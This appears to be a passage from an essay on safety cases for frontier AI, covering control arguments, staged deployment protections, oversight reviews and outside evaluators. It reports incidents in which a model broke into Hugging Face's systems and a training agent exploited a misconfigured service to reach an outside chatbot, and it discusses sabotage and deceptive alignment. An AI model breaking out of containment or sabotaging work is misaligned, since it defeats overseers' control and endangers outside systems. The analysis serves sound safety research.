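| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser has the same flaw |

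The claim that a model is incapable of causing harm is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. A company whose model has broken into another company's systems can no longer make that claim and has to rely on arguments about control or trustworthiness.

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a control argument with the UK government's AI Security Institute. It concerns a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to prevent it from leaking data. A red team builds models that try to leak data and runs them in a copy of the company's environment. The argument depends on whether the red team brought out the model's full ability, whether the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and whether the company extrapolates cautiously from the tests.

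This avoids the problem that an agent may hide its aims when it recognizes a test, because the red team makes the model try to cause harm. The other problems remain. In the July incident, the weak point was a shared service, so testing in a copy of the environment without that service would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

### How safety engineers judge these cases

Feakins and colleagues assess this work by the standards of safety engineering. They argue that the main reason to write safety cases for AI is that safety cases have worked in other industries, and that this reason no longer holds if AI developers leave out the methods that made them work.

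Their strongest criticism is that many of these cases start too late. Developers train a model, test it and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing unacceptable. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. A safety case for AI built the same way would also cover development choices, such as which training data to remove.

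Events soon supported this criticism. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Two months later, a model that OpenAI was still testing and had no plans to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so an argument about whether it was safe to release would have come too late.

Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how the arguments fit together. In one published template, test evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why a model that fails the tests couldn't help with a real attack. A reviewer would look for a defeater in that gap.

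In their own example, written in Goal Structuring Notation, the main claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim between dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, and call for controls during development, at release and afterwards. This is more complete than a case based only on final tests, but the results are placeholders. One piece of evidence is an "X% decrease" in harmful outputs after the developer filters the training data. Even with a real number, a percentage decrease wouldn't show whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The argument also depends on "confidence in completeness" of its list of hazards, and no safety case for an open environment has been able to prove that such a list is complete.

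Lee and colleagues go into more detail, classifying claims, arguments and evidence and providing reusable patterns for four recurring problems: capabilities discovered only in testing, a lack of agreed right answers, frequent updates, and decisions based on risk thresholds. When there is no agreed right answer, the developer can argue that the AI is no worse than the system it replaces. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that often nobody has formally certified that system either, which gives the comparison the same weakness as the 510(k) route for medical devices.

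The case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. A company could lose a contract because of a wrong result, but officials can review the decision and may be able to reverse it. The example is therefore useful for ordinary applications, but it is much weaker evidence that the patterns would work for hazards that cause irreversible harm.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI tightened its rules after the July incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Full safety cases are still an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI accepts that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

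According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines contain several practices that safety engineers would recognise. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A new weakness that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

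The dissent report is a search for defeaters. The automatic pause is a fail-safe design because the run pauses if a reviewer does nothing. But the reviewers with vetoes all work for the company whose model they are judging.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the protections in place from training to release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

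| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to source code and internal messages | The model's own alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

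In the research stage, OpenAI takes a view close to Bloomfield and Rushby's, because it doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Later stages depend more on the model's own good behaviour. This is hard to avoid if the model is to be useful, but it means the protection that engineers can best assure becomes weaker just as more people are exposed. The evidence about alignment therefore has to become much stronger before each move to a later stage, and the value of the review depends on how well it tests whether this has happened.

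On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

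OpenAI also has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system fails, output stops too. The delay after an order resembles the shuttle's stopping distance, because agents can keep acting until output stops. If 10,000 agents each act once every five seconds, they take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds. Most of the delay in September came before the order to stop, so the more important change is that monitoring now halts a run automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

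Since 2025, OpenAI has divided the evidence for public releases into two reports. One assesses whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and the other whether the safeguards are strong enough. The reports correspond roughly to the inability and control arguments. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises OpenAI's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

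### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work on its own initiative. The report argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't carry out complex sabotage without being noticed. It concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. An internal team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed the report. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with every step. The report was closer to an ordinary safety case than a list of test scores is, because readers could see the argument and dispute parts of it.

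Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a relevant capability level. The framework also requires these reviews for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Their shared elements include conditions for halting development and an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. A commitment to halt is useful, but a safety case also needs evidence that the company can detect when the conditions for halting have been met.

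### Who reviews the evidence from outside

Outside organisations have examined some of this evidence. After the July incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigations. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its work from inside the company.

The assessors' access is already in dispute. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

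Apollo was due to send six evaluators for four months. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could find a fault in that part of the training but couldn't judge a claim about the whole model. A safety case should state such limits as part of its context, so that readers don't assume the review was broader than it was.

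Assessors also depend on staff who will speak openly to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff and that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. Jasmine Wang had helped to lead the company's safety case programme. This is their side of a dispute, but such fear would weaken any review, because assessors may not learn from documents alone what worries the people who wrote them.

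OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a frontier developer's proposal for a system of private assessors, suggests that government assessments might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. A government body would face the same shortage of skilled reviewers as the shuttle's approval authority. But the company under review would not choose its own assessor, and if the government body had legal powers, it could demand the evidence it needed and delay a release until it had seen that evidence.
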